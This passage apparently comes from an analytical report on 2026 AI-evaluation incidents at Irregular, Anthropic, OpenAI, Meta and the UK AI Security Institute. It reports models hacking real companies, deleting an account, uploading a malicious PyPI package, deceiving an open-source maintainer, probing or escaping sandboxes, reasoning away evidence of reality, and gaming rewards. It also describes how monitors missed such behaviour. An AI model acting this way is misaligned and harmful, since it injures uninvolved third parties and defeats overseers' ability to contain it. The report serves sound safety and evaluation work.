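The records that outsiders would need are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Training data and model reasoning are valuable to a competitor mainly in bulk, so Apollo suggests that evaluators work on the developer's own computers, with a limit on how much data they can take out. An algorithm or the source of a dataset may fit in a few sentences, which an evaluator could remember despite any network controls. For those secrets, Apollo relies mostly on confidentiality agreements. It points out that financial auditors, chip factories and security firms already handle the secrets of competing clients.

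Developers could also start by sharing less sensitive material, such as an old run or only the data from between two neighbouring checkpoints whose behaviour differs sharply. Alternatively, evaluators could write instructions for an AI grader that the developer runs on its own data, returning only the scores. For Google's run, the grader would only have needed to check whether a solution used a shortcut and whether the reasoning mentioned it. The evaluators would not have seen any attempts, but they would have had to trust Google to run the grader on all the data. Apollo also expects that evaluators would need some raw examples to write good questions for the grader.

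The burden on developers is a weaker objection. Tests of a finished model can delay its release, while Apollo expects that evaluators can assess a training run as it proceeds without delaying anything. Apollo is right about the timing, but a developer would still have to provide computing power and staff who could explain its systems, at a stage when, by Apollo's own account, the developer's alignment teams are rushed. Assessments that never delay training also cannot stop it, so if evaluators are to influence training, the developer has to decide beforehand which findings would make it pause.

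Apollo acknowledges that it cannot promise developers much in return. An outsider might find a broken grader a few days early and save the developer some money. But developers already have good reason to look for faults that hold back a model's abilities, and they know their own systems better. Outsiders are most useful for finding problems that do not hurt the product, but developers have the least reason to pay for that work. Apollo does not expect regulation to require these assessments in time, so it depends on developers to volunteer.

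Outsiders also lack experience with training runs of this size, and they can't gain it without access that developers are reluctant to give to inexperienced people. Apollo proposes starting with fixed tests, which developers could run themselves now, and working out the deeper inspections jointly on small pieces of data. Evaluators who worked with several developers could then build knowledge that no single company has, but only if the practice became common. Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it has a stake in persuading developers. Its case for letting outsiders inspect graders is still good, because anyone who could see what the grader was reading could easily have found the fault at Google.

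## Irregular's test environment and the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta incidents

In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into the systems of real organisations during hacking tests built by Irregular, the security company that later tested Astra. Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, these models did not have to get past any barrier to get online. The prompts told Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that they had no internet access, but Irregular's environment gave them access by mistake. Nobody had checked every connection before the runs.

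### An open connection

Anthropic attributed the fault to a misunderstanding between the two companies. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that the tests had run without their isolation controls and that Irregular fixed this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*. No one had noticed the problem until July, about six months after the first known incident.

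Such a misunderstanding is easy to make because some hacking tests are supposed to have internet access, so one company can assume that a connection is closed while the other assumes that it should be open. Irregular's mid-August account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, argues that controlled access is sometimes needed for realism. Settings also differ between experiments, and Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models. It now plans to agree each test's set-up with its customers in writing.

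The models got online in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7's container had direct internet access. An unreleased Anthropic research model went through the target machines it was supposed to attack, which were online. Claude Mythos 5 found login details inside the exercise that let it reach the internet. An engineer who tried to open a web page from the model's own workstation would have caught the fault in Opus 4.7's test, but might have missed the other two.

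### Anthropic's four incidents

The earliest known incident, in January 2026, involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that another machine was using. It recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to give up, but the command for doing so did not work because of a mistake in Anthropic's harness. It tried seven more times. It also looked for other routes to the target, reached the internet, and gained administrator access to an outside party's machine, where it collected more login details and read one person's personal information. The run ended when the model used up its token allowance.

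Opus 4.7 attacked the correct target for about 1,800 actions without finding the flag, then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one. This happened in four runs of the test, and the model obtained login details and entered a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In the most aggressive run, it also deleted a user's account.

Irregular's environment had set the target machine to switch off after 24 hours, and when it did, the research model lost its target. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was in a sealed replica. It assumed neighbouring machines were other competitors' targets and broke into one company's system. When it recognised the company's name, it declared the company out of scope and stopped.

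Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store from which most Python software is installed. It tried hard to open an account there, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One of these systems leaked its login details, and Mythos 5 used them to enter its owner's live database.

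In every case except possibly that of Mythos 5, the model went outside the test environment after the legitimate task had become impossible or the model had failed to complete it. Anthropic is unsure whether the Python package was part of the intended solution to Mythos 5's task. If it was, the task itself directed the model towards a public service, which the test had to imitate convincingly and keep separate from the real one.

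### How a made-up name led to real companies

Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that OpenAI's models had been involved too. OpenAI (2026) describes a test in which the fictional target's name matched a real domain. A model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found login details and used them to operate the site. Irregular had found no effect beyond the site's own data but was still investigating.

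Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems and altered its internal environment, according to a report summarised in Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model ‘hacked’ another company's systems during testing*. Meta confirmed that its model had exploited a weakness in an outside service. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* that Meta also promised a full retrospective.

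In a published letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta to answer by September 7 whether the task was solvable, whether anyone had monitored the run live, and whether Meta had re-run the model from earlier points. The letter also refers to "successful efforts by these models to gain unauthorized internet access", which fits OpenAI's July incident better than Irregular's tests, where the connection was already open.

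In the scenario Irregular describes, the model had to help a malicious employee get data from a company's production database. The instructions gave the company's name and the addresses of its simulated machines. In most runs the models kept to those addresses, but in a handful, a model looked for the company elsewhere. Because the internet connection was open and the name matched a real company's, the model found that company's site, which looked like the target. It would have found nothing on a closed network, and probably no plausible target if nobody else had used the name. The site had weak security, so most leading models could break into it easily.

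Opus 4.7 did not think the website was fake. When Anthropic stopped the transcript at various points and asked, the model said in 89% of its answers that it was dealing with a real company, and in 75% that it was authorised to access the system. It thought a real company had most likely made an arrangement with the organisers. When Anthropic asked who had given permission, the model conceded every time that it had none.

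Someone may register a domain name after a test has been designed, so Irregular wants to check the name again before every run. Testers could also register the domain themselves, which would cost little and keep the scenario realistic. Neither precaution would stop a model from moving on to a different site with a somewhat similar name, as one model did. Some domain endings, such as ".test", are reserved so that nobody can register them, but using one would reveal to the model that it was in a test.

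A closed network would have prevented all of the other incidents at Anthropic, but a better name would not have, because they came from different scenarios.

### What the first review missed

On July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach of Hugging Face, Anthropic began its review and stopped all cyber evaluations. By the next day it had found three incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The two affected organisations that it managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions, so Anthropic could not have relied on victims to report them.

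The fourth incident, in January, was not among those 141,006 runs, so even a perfect review of their transcripts would have missed it. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic found the missing set in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

SC Media's commentary on these cases, *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, suggests that evaluators record the configuration behind each run, so that if they later discover a fault, they can tell every customer which runs it affected. With such a record, Anthropic could have listed the runs with an open connection instead of searching for them.

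The second review covered about 481 million transcripts, including ones from RL and from many evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding the four again is some evidence that the method works. A search that caught only half of such incidents would find all four about 6% of the time, so this one probably catches more than half. But a search that caught 80% would find all four 41% of the time, so this one could still have missed some. Anthropic also knew what the four incidents looked like before it started the second review, which may have made them easier to find.

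### Sampling transcripts or testing the connection

Before July, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations live. For the rest, it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. If reviewers choose a fraction *f* of the transcripts at random, the chance that they miss all six of the runs in question is about (1 − *f*)^6. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts (*f* ≈ 0.7%) has about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six.

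To have a 95% chance of finding a break-in, the reviewers would need to read about 55,000 transcripts, or 39% of the total. At one minute each, that would take more than 900 hours, and a transcript with nearly 2,000 actions would take far longer than a minute to read. If the reviewers recognised only half of the break-ins they read, the chance of finding one in a sample of 1,000 would fall to about 2%.

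Testing the connection is much easier because open routes to the internet are far more common than break-ins. Anthropic selected the 141,006 runs because it thought Claude could have got online in them. Where it was right, an engineer could have found an open route before the model took its first action. Only six of the runs ended in a break-in. The engineer would need to try an outside address from every machine in the exercise, including the targets, and with any login details the model might find. With ten machines, this might take 15 minutes.

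A later change to the settings can open a new gap, as happened at OpenAI, so testers need to repeat the check before each new set of runs. They also need some monitoring for faults that appear during a run.

Irregular says such monitoring is hard because a hacking test is full of suspicious activity, and existing tools flag the attacks the model is supposed to carry out. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. This fairly describes how hard it is to judge attacks from logs. But in an environment that should have no internet access, any successful outside connection other than the link to the model itself is a fault, whatever the model does with it. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* reports that outside experts made a similar point to CNBC, saying that monitoring could have detected the connection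 in time to stop the test.

### Whether the models were at fault

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompts had misinformed the models, and the models had mostly said that what they found was part of the exercise. On September 9, Anthropic revised that view, saying it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, in which they explained away evidence that the internet was real, and for recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task.

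To test for bias, Anthropic showed each output from the incident in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted the evidence as pointing to real systems for only 1% of its actions. It had described the outputs as part of a simulation 72% of the time and had not addressed whether they were real the rest of the time.

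That comparison somewhat overstates the bias, because the copies had not seen the prompt. Suppose the prompt justified odds of 99 to 1 that everything within reach was simulated, and that each output was four times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. After one such output, a model should still be 96% confident that it is in a simulation. After five, it should be 91% confident that the systems are real. The outputs are not fully independent, because a very faithful replica could have produced all five, but Mythos 5 saw far more than five. The prompt can explain the model's initial mistake much better than its failure to reconsider.

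Anthropic then re-ran the models from points in the original transcripts, changing what they saw.

| Model | What Anthropic added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | Signs that the systems were real | It mentioned that the target might be real in 88% of re-runs, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often |
| Mythos 5 | A direct statement that the host was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, though in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated alternative |
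| Research model, on recognising a real company | A statement in its own reasoning that the systems were real | It stopped every time, compared with 5.5% without the statement |
| Research model, after losing its target | Permission to give up, and a command for doing so | It gave up every time within four turns |
| Opus 4.7, on finding the real company | A record showing that the business was years old | It engaged with the site in 67% of re-runs, compared with 69% before |
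| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site forbidding access | It engaged with the site in 23% of re-runs, nearly always only reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | It never engaged with the site |

The result for Mythos 5 is the best evidence of recklessness. If the model had gone ahead only because it was sure that nothing was real, making it doubt this should have changed its behaviour. Opus 4.7 already thought the company was real, and it stopped when it learned that it had no permission. An evaluator testing a new checkpoint would not know which of these warnings the model needed.

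The experiments also gave Anthropic less reason to take comfort from its July finding that its newest model, the research model, stopped by itself. When Anthropic replayed that moment and let the model take up to ten more actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays. If each further ten actions gave it the same independent chance of stopping, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued for much longer.

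These methods have limits. A re-run begins with a model already partway through an attack, which may encourage it to continue. AI graders classified most of the results, and people could not check them all. Tools meant to interpret a model's internal activity gave Anthropic weak signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it did not write down, but the company trusts those results less than the models' written reasoning and answers to questions.

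The operational and alignment explanations are compatible. Closing the connection would have protected the outside organisations from all the models, but with it open, the choice of model still made a difference. When Anthropic placed other models at the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 always declined to take the next step, while Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time. Irregular wrote that the incident it examined revealed nothing notable about the capabilities or behaviour of any particular model. That is reasonable for capabilities, since the site was easy to break into, but Anthropic's results suggest that the models differ considerably in their willingness to try.

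### Tests in a replica

To study this willingness more systematically, Anthropic built hacking tasks in which another AI model simulated the surrounding world and the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Anthropic counted how often a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. Across 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so in 82%, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 33%, Opus 5 in 31% and Sonnet 5 in 12%, the lowest rate.

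The newer models did better, but Anthropic warns against taking the percentages literally. The AI model running the simulation was trying to provoke misbehaviour, and nobody knows how often such situations arise in real use. Any replica also has the problem that the tested model may detect it. In every harmful run, the tested model had correctly described the situation as at least partly fake.

This makes it hard to predict what the models would do on the real internet. Tests in a replica show how a model acts when it thinks nothing is real, but not how often it would wrongly think that about the real internet. Suppose a model decides that a replica is fake in 60% of runs and causes harm in half of those, so it causes harm in 30% of all runs. On the real internet, it might wrongly decide that its surroundings are fake in only 10% of runs, and it would then cause harm in 5%. But if a prompt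 wrongly told it that it had no internet access, it might make that mistake as often as it correctly recognises a replica, and the rate of harm would return to 30%.

Some models evidently try to escape sandboxes outside hacking tests too. Anthropic gave models ordinary programming tasks that they could not complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox. Mythos 5 tried to get out in about 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic writes that Mythos 5 was the most likely to do this, but its chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

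Anthropic tested models in a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face. None of its production models attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained to reward hack did so in 38% of runs. This is stronger evidence than OpenAI's records from the spring that rewarding shortcuts in training can lead to more serious misbehaviour elsewhere. It doesn't show that reward hacking caused the incidents in Irregular's environment.

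### A decision made while training Mythos 5

Anthropic could not find a single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, but it identified a decision that probably made the problem worse. It had trained two versions of the model. One version's training included some early exercises meant to teach it to respect limits, for example by rewarding it only for accepting failure at an impossible task. The other version's training left these exercises out, partly because Anthropic suspected that they made the model lazy.

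The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, and it became Mythos 5. Anthropic now says leaving out the exercises was a mistake. In a later experiment, Anthropic started from a checkpoint midway through RL and trained with a wider set of these exercises. The average score for biased reasoning, on a scale where 10 is worst, fell from 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which came from the same checkpoint, scored 4.1.

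A pre-set criterion would probably not have changed the decision, because a criterion is useful only if the test covers the right situation. Anthropic's tests had never included a hacking exercise with mixed signs of realism and no permitted solution, so they could not measure the behaviour that mattered most.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of RL on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers. Anthropic changed the training environments and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits.

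Its newer measurements suggest that checkpoints may need stronger containment than finished models. Early in RL, Opus 5 averaged about 4.4 for biased reasoning, slightly higher than the finished Mythos 5. Late in training, its score had fallen to about 1.7. An evaluator who used the finished model's behaviour to judge the risk of testing the early checkpoint would have badly underestimated that risk.

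### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular says that all the public disclosures concern the same underlying issue, that the issue came from a single evaluation scenario, and that they are "not materially separate incidents". But Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and that the fourth involved a different challenge in the same environment. The incidents therefore do not seem to share a scenario, though they may share a configuration fault.

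Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, criticised the same claim in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He said that a shared cause does not turn several incidents into a single incident. He also noted that Irregular gives three explanations for the matching name: a human oversight, a domain so obscure that the initial check missed it, and the possibility that new domains appear after a test is designed. Repeating the check before each run would help mainly in the last case.

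Woodward's broader complaint was that outsiders could not verify anything in the account, because it has no dates, no named people responsible for the repairs and no way to measure improvement. Irregular also gives no total number of incidents, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the public disclosures are complete. Earlier in August, it had declined to say whether the fault had affected other customers, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

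Some of the criticism goes too far. Irregular's post says twice that the affected third parties had been notified, although The Record says that the post did not say whether they had been. Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, called the account "full of excuses", but some of the details he may have had in mind are useful to other testers. The short deadlines Irregular describes, and how late in a run the trouble came, help explain why ordinary reviews missed it.

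An independent investigation could settle some of these questions. In September, METR agreed to examine Anthropic's four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the incident period. As of November 23, METR's list of publications included no report on the incidents. METR (2026) also scanned its own evaluations by the end of August and found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

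According to The Decoder, METR thinks such an investigation should establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with what safeguards. For Irregular's tests, it would also help to know how many runs of each scenario had an open connection. Six break-ins in 141,006 runs is about one in 23,500, but those runs include many kinds of test. If only 400 of them used the scenario with the matching name, for example, the four break-ins by Opus 4.7 would be a rate of one in 100.

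### What Anthropic now requires of outside testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models after the incidents. Before resuming them, it asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices, which it published on August 31. Anthropic says it also follows these practices.

By default, a hacking test must run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and testers must verify this before every evaluation. If a test needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope.

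Before the real runs, the model under test should try to break out of the sandbox. It first examines the configuration for weaknesses, then attempts an escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the rehearsal closely. It has no internet access and ideally takes place inside a second sandbox. Anthropic recommends a long rehearsal, because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs and a short rehearsal could miss a rare escape. A rehearsal of 100 runs would have only about a 10% chance of revealing an escape that happens once in 1,000 runs.

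Testers must also confirm that each task is solvable, but this would not have been enough in two of Anthropic's incidents. The research model's task was solvable until its target switched off after 24 hours, and the Opus 4.6 checkpoint's task was solvable until the model broke it. The harness should keep checking that the target is working and end the run if it is not. Testers should also check that the command for giving up works, since the research model used it every time Anthropic offered it just after the target had gone down.

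Every prompt must specify which targets and actions are permitted. Anthropic wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the network is misconfigured, the claim becomes false and may lead the model to misinterpret what it finds, but the instruction still applies.

However, an instruction given at the start of a long run may become less effective as the run continues. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 of its permitted scope just before a harmful action, the model stopped in 90% of re-runs, compared with 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. The harness could repeat the limits regularly, especially whenever the model contacts a new machine.

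Finally, testers must monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity during the run, and end the exercise if the model leaves its scope. A monitor should not rely too heavily on the reasoning. One of Anthropic's monitors, designed for reviewing transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning mentioned a simulation and the monitor therefore classed the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. With the research model, however, the monitor needed the reasoning, because it detected the harm only after the model had described it. Testers could run one monitor that reads the reasoning and another that does not, and stop the run if either raises an alarm.

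## The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs and its rebuilt environment

In July 2026, AI agents in a hacking exercise at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted real people and organisations over the internet. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, unlike Irregular, which had left its connection open by mistake. The exercise was partly a check on a test environment, because AISI was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one.

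### Two ranges and seven models

Seven models made 122 attempts at a hacking challenge on the two ranges between July 25 and 28, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later. Comparing results from the two ranges can reveal mistakes in the new one. If a model usually succeeds on the old range but always fails on the new one, the new one is either harder or partly broken, and engineers can read the transcripts to find out which.

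AISI ran Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol far more often than the other five models, which had about nine runs each. If AISI split those runs evenly between the ranges, each of the five had only four or five attempts per range. A model that normally succeeds half the time would fail all of four attempts about 6% of the time, so the comparison could expose a badly broken range but not a modest difference in difficulty.

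AISI used virtual machines to separate the agents from the rest of its systems. It gave the agents internet access because a capable human attacker would have it, and switched off the developers' misuse filters. AISI counted 19 actions on the live internet that were outside the scope of the test, across 10 of the 122 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
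| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to deceive the project's maintainer. A bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, and the maintainer rejected the code.

AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions caused real-world harm. It admits that in several cases alert people, rather than a technical barrier, narrowly prevented it.

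The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) warns that 17 actions against 2 "is a count, not a rate", because AISI has not established that it tested the two models under the same conditions. Comparing runs is a little fairer, since one agent took most of the actions. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%. If the runs were independent and the conditions equal, a gap at least that large, with Mythos 5 higher, would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

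But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. Later agents found the messages and reused accounts and material it had left behind. AISI had isolated the agents from its own systems, but they could still share information through the public internet, much as Artifactory had allowed at OpenAI. So evaluators can't guarantee that each run on a range with open internet access measures one agent working alone.

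The other five models never went out of scope, which is weak evidence that they would have behaved better. A model that goes out of scope in 28% of its runs still has about a 5% chance of staying in scope in all of nine runs.

### A fault that no connection test would find

SC Media's commentary on the Irregular incidents notes that a test's agreed scope can be correct while its environment is wrong. AISI's case was nearly the reverse, since the network worked as its operators intended and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox. An engineer who tried an outside address from every machine would have found the connection open, as planned.

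AISI had already done work on leaks. In March it published a benchmark that measures whether agents can escape from containers, and in early July it described using frontier models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations. Neither the benchmark nor the search would have caught an intentional connection.

A more useful check would have compared what the agents needed with what the connection allowed. AISI says it granted access so agents could download tools for their task. The connection also let them open accounts, send files to strangers and propose changes to other people's software. If someone had written "download tools" beside the network settings before the runs began, the mismatch would have been fairly easy to see.

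The agents had open network access, but nobody had "explicitly told" them what they were prohibited from doing online, according to AISI's technical report, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI said it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions.

The task was also very hard, and in some runs a mistake in the prompt made it look impossible. The agent wrongly concluded that every solution required going beyond the intended scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive methods, which fits what happened at OpenAI and Anthropic. But difficulty doesn't explain every case, because in some runs the agent went out of scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

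AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and says it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. It had reason to do so on July 21, four days before the runs began, when it reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### Would a clearer prompt have been enough?

AISI's later test of Astra suggests that stating the scope helps a great deal. Attacks on outside targets fell from 12% of runs to 2 in 500 when the stated scope ruled out internet access. Even at that lower rate, 122 runs would have about a 39% chance of including at least one attack.

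Mythos 5 may be harder to restrain. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes a further study of the incident, which AISI published on October 23. Researchers gave the model a summary of what it had done so far, like those long-running agents use when the full record gets too long to keep. They then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. When they edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the evaluation, the model attacked about as often as before. It would agree that the attack was harmful and then carry it out.

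AISI calls this motivated reasoning, and it resembles the biased reasoning that Anthropic had found in the same model. One sign was that the model wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, but never that simulated targets were real. If it had only been confused, it should have made some errors in the other direction too.

These results are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's re-runs of the Python package incident, in which Mythos 5 always abandoned its original route once told that the host was on the public internet. Where the statement appears may matter, as it did with Anthropic's reminders, because a model may easily miss a line in a long summary. AISI's edit also gave the model a fact about the target, not an order to leave it alone, so the study doesn't show that an explicit prohibition would have failed.

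The attack rate also depended on the model. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports that Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, and three other models began it in 0% to 13%. Even 13% is too high for an open connection, because if ten runs reached a similar point, the chance of at least one attack would be about 75%.

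### Three days before an alarm

On the morning of July 28, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code. Within an hour of the alert, AISI had terminated every run and isolated the machines. OpenAI's staff had also traced their agents' activity quickly in June, but they let the run continue.

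Detection was much slower, because the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on July 25. AISI's monitoring covered its systems in general and wasn't designed to follow an evaluation in progress. The alert also depended on some luck, because the agent used Tor to get round GitHub's restrictions and might otherwise have used an ordinary connection that looked like permitted traffic. A member of staff who read the latest part of the transcript every eight hours would have had four chances to stop the 34-hour attack.

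In its statement on the year's incidents, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) called for real-time oversight and said relying only on detection after the fact "will not be enough". According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. Whether they would have depends on the monitor, because one of Anthropic's monitors missed nearly all of Mythos 5's actions in the Python package incident.

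An open connection makes live monitoring harder because testers can't treat every outside connection as a fault, as they could in a sealed range. The monitor has to distinguish an agent fetching a scanning tool from one opening an account under a false name. Simple rules could still catch much of the misuse, such as one that holds any request to upload a file, create an account or post a message. AISI's agents did not need to do any of these to download tools.

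### What AISI changed before it resumed

After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and set three conditions for restarting them: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs its tests and their environments. On October 1, a little over nine weeks after the alert, AISI announced that it had met all three. NCSC supported the work.

Evaluators now have to justify internet access for each test, which used to be the default on cyber ranges. AISI is also adding network controls to the ranges that can allow some kinds of traffic and block others. All its other evaluations already used such controls, so the tests with the most dangerous prompts had the weakest network restrictions.

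A list of approved addresses would be the simplest control of this kind, but it might not have stopped the July attack. The agent submitted its malicious code to GitHub, which would probably have been on the list because it is an obvious place to get hacking tools. To let agents download tools from GitHub without submitting code to it, AISI would need a control that examines what each request does. Alternatively, it could copy the tools onto its own server and block GitHub entirely, which is safer as long as agents cannot escape through that server, as OpenAI's agents did through Artifactory.

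The new monitoring follows an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block out-of-scope actions. Blocking protects outsiders faster than flagging because nobody has to read an alert first, but a mistaken block can ruin a legitimate attempt and lower the score. An evaluator can record every block and repeat the runs in which a block was mistaken.

AISI now designs tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its remit, so evaluators should limit in advance how far it could get. To address the mistaken prompts, AISI is also adding checks that a task is correctly specified and that the intended route works. A person or a script could check the route by following it from start to finish using only the information in the prompt. In July, this would have exposed the missing instructions before AISI tested any model.

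AISI called the finished work a first phase and resumed most of its evaluations. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that by October 12 AISI was testing new frontier models again, including Gemini 4 Argon. The US government had also hindered such testing earlier by blocking testers outside the United States from accessing these models. In August, AISI had also begun auditing past evaluations for behaviour like that in the incident, and was discussing the scope of an independent review with METR.

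The new safeguards do not rule out configuration errors. In a range that AISI reported on in December, a router fault gave the models a better starting position than intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

### What an offline test can miss

Evaluators have good reason to want an internet connection, because real attackers look up documentation, download tools and rent servers. A model that can do none of this may appear weaker than it is. Irregular argues that this loss of realism undercuts a test's purpose of reducing the risk of misuse after a model's release.

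Suppose a developer will pause training if a checkpoint solves more than 40 of 100 hacking tasks. The checkpoint solves 36 offline but would solve 46 if it could use the internet to look things up and fetch tools, so the offline test lets training continue when it should have stopped. One remedy is to lower the threshold for offline tests. If earlier comparisons suggest that internet access adds about ten tasks, the developer can pause at 30. This will sometimes cause an unnecessary pause, but the burden falls on the developer rather than on outsiders. The gap may grow as models become better at using the internet, so someone has to remeasure it from time to time.

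A connected test exposes people who never agreed to take part. In AISI's case, they were programmers with no link to the institute or the exercise, and they had to recognise and resist an attack from a model that the public could not buy in that configuration. The public may benefit from knowing what such a model can do, but that does not entitle evaluators to test it on particular people without their consent.

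The July attack also could not have improved the measurement. The agent had found a project whose name matched a word in the range's theme and wrongly inferred that the project's software could lead to a machine inside the range. Every machine that counted towards the score was simulated, so no real person could legitimately help the agent reach one. For a range like this, most of the realism that an internet connection adds comes from reading and downloading, and evaluators can block nearly everything else with little downside.

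The argument is weaker for tests of abilities that involve people. For example, an attacker might trick an employee into revealing a password. Evaluators cannot measure how well a model does this on a range with no employees, so they would need simulated employees or volunteers who had agreed to be deceived.

### Replicas, approved destinations and supervised access

Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA sin convertir a terceros en parte* reports that Ava Callegari, writing on the news site WebProNews, proposed testing agents in stages. Tests would begin in simulated networks with copies of real services and invented targets. They would then move to closely monitored environments where agents could reach approved destinations holding decoy data. Evaluators would allow access to outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval for certain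 actions.

Google already uses copied services to test an agent in its Chrome browser that carries out tasks on websites for the user. Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes an artificial web with thousands of simulated sites. When the agent opens the address of a well-known site, the sandbox intercepts the connection and sends it to a local program, which returns an imitation of the site. The agent sees the usual address, but no request leaves the sandbox. Google rejected the simpler option of hosting the copies under an obviously artificial address because it made the model suspect it was being tested. The copies also make results easier to reproduce, since real websites change and actions taken on them in one run could affect the next.

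With this approach, the malicious code in AISI's exercise would have gone to a copy of GitHub, and the maintainer would have been simulated. AISI could have studied the whole attack without involving anyone outside the exercise. It did something similar in its September test of Astra, where the outside targets were simulated.

It is harder to prepare copies of the web pages an agent will need for hacking tests than for ordinary browsing tests. Google can predict that an agent asked to find a podcast will visit a video site, but a hacking agent may look for an obscure manual or a ten-year-old discussion of a bug. If the copies cover 99% of the pages an agent requests, an agent that makes 200 requests has an 87% chance of requesting at least one missing page. A missing page can make the task harder than intended, and can also show the agent that its environment is artificial.

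Models may notice in other ways that they are being tested. In April, AISI reported that an open-source agent in a sandbox on its research platform had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of its human operators was, despite the institute's first countermeasures. Because models may notice the test, replicas, like Anthropic's simulated tasks, are more reliable for measuring hacking ability than for predicting whether a model would attack a real person.

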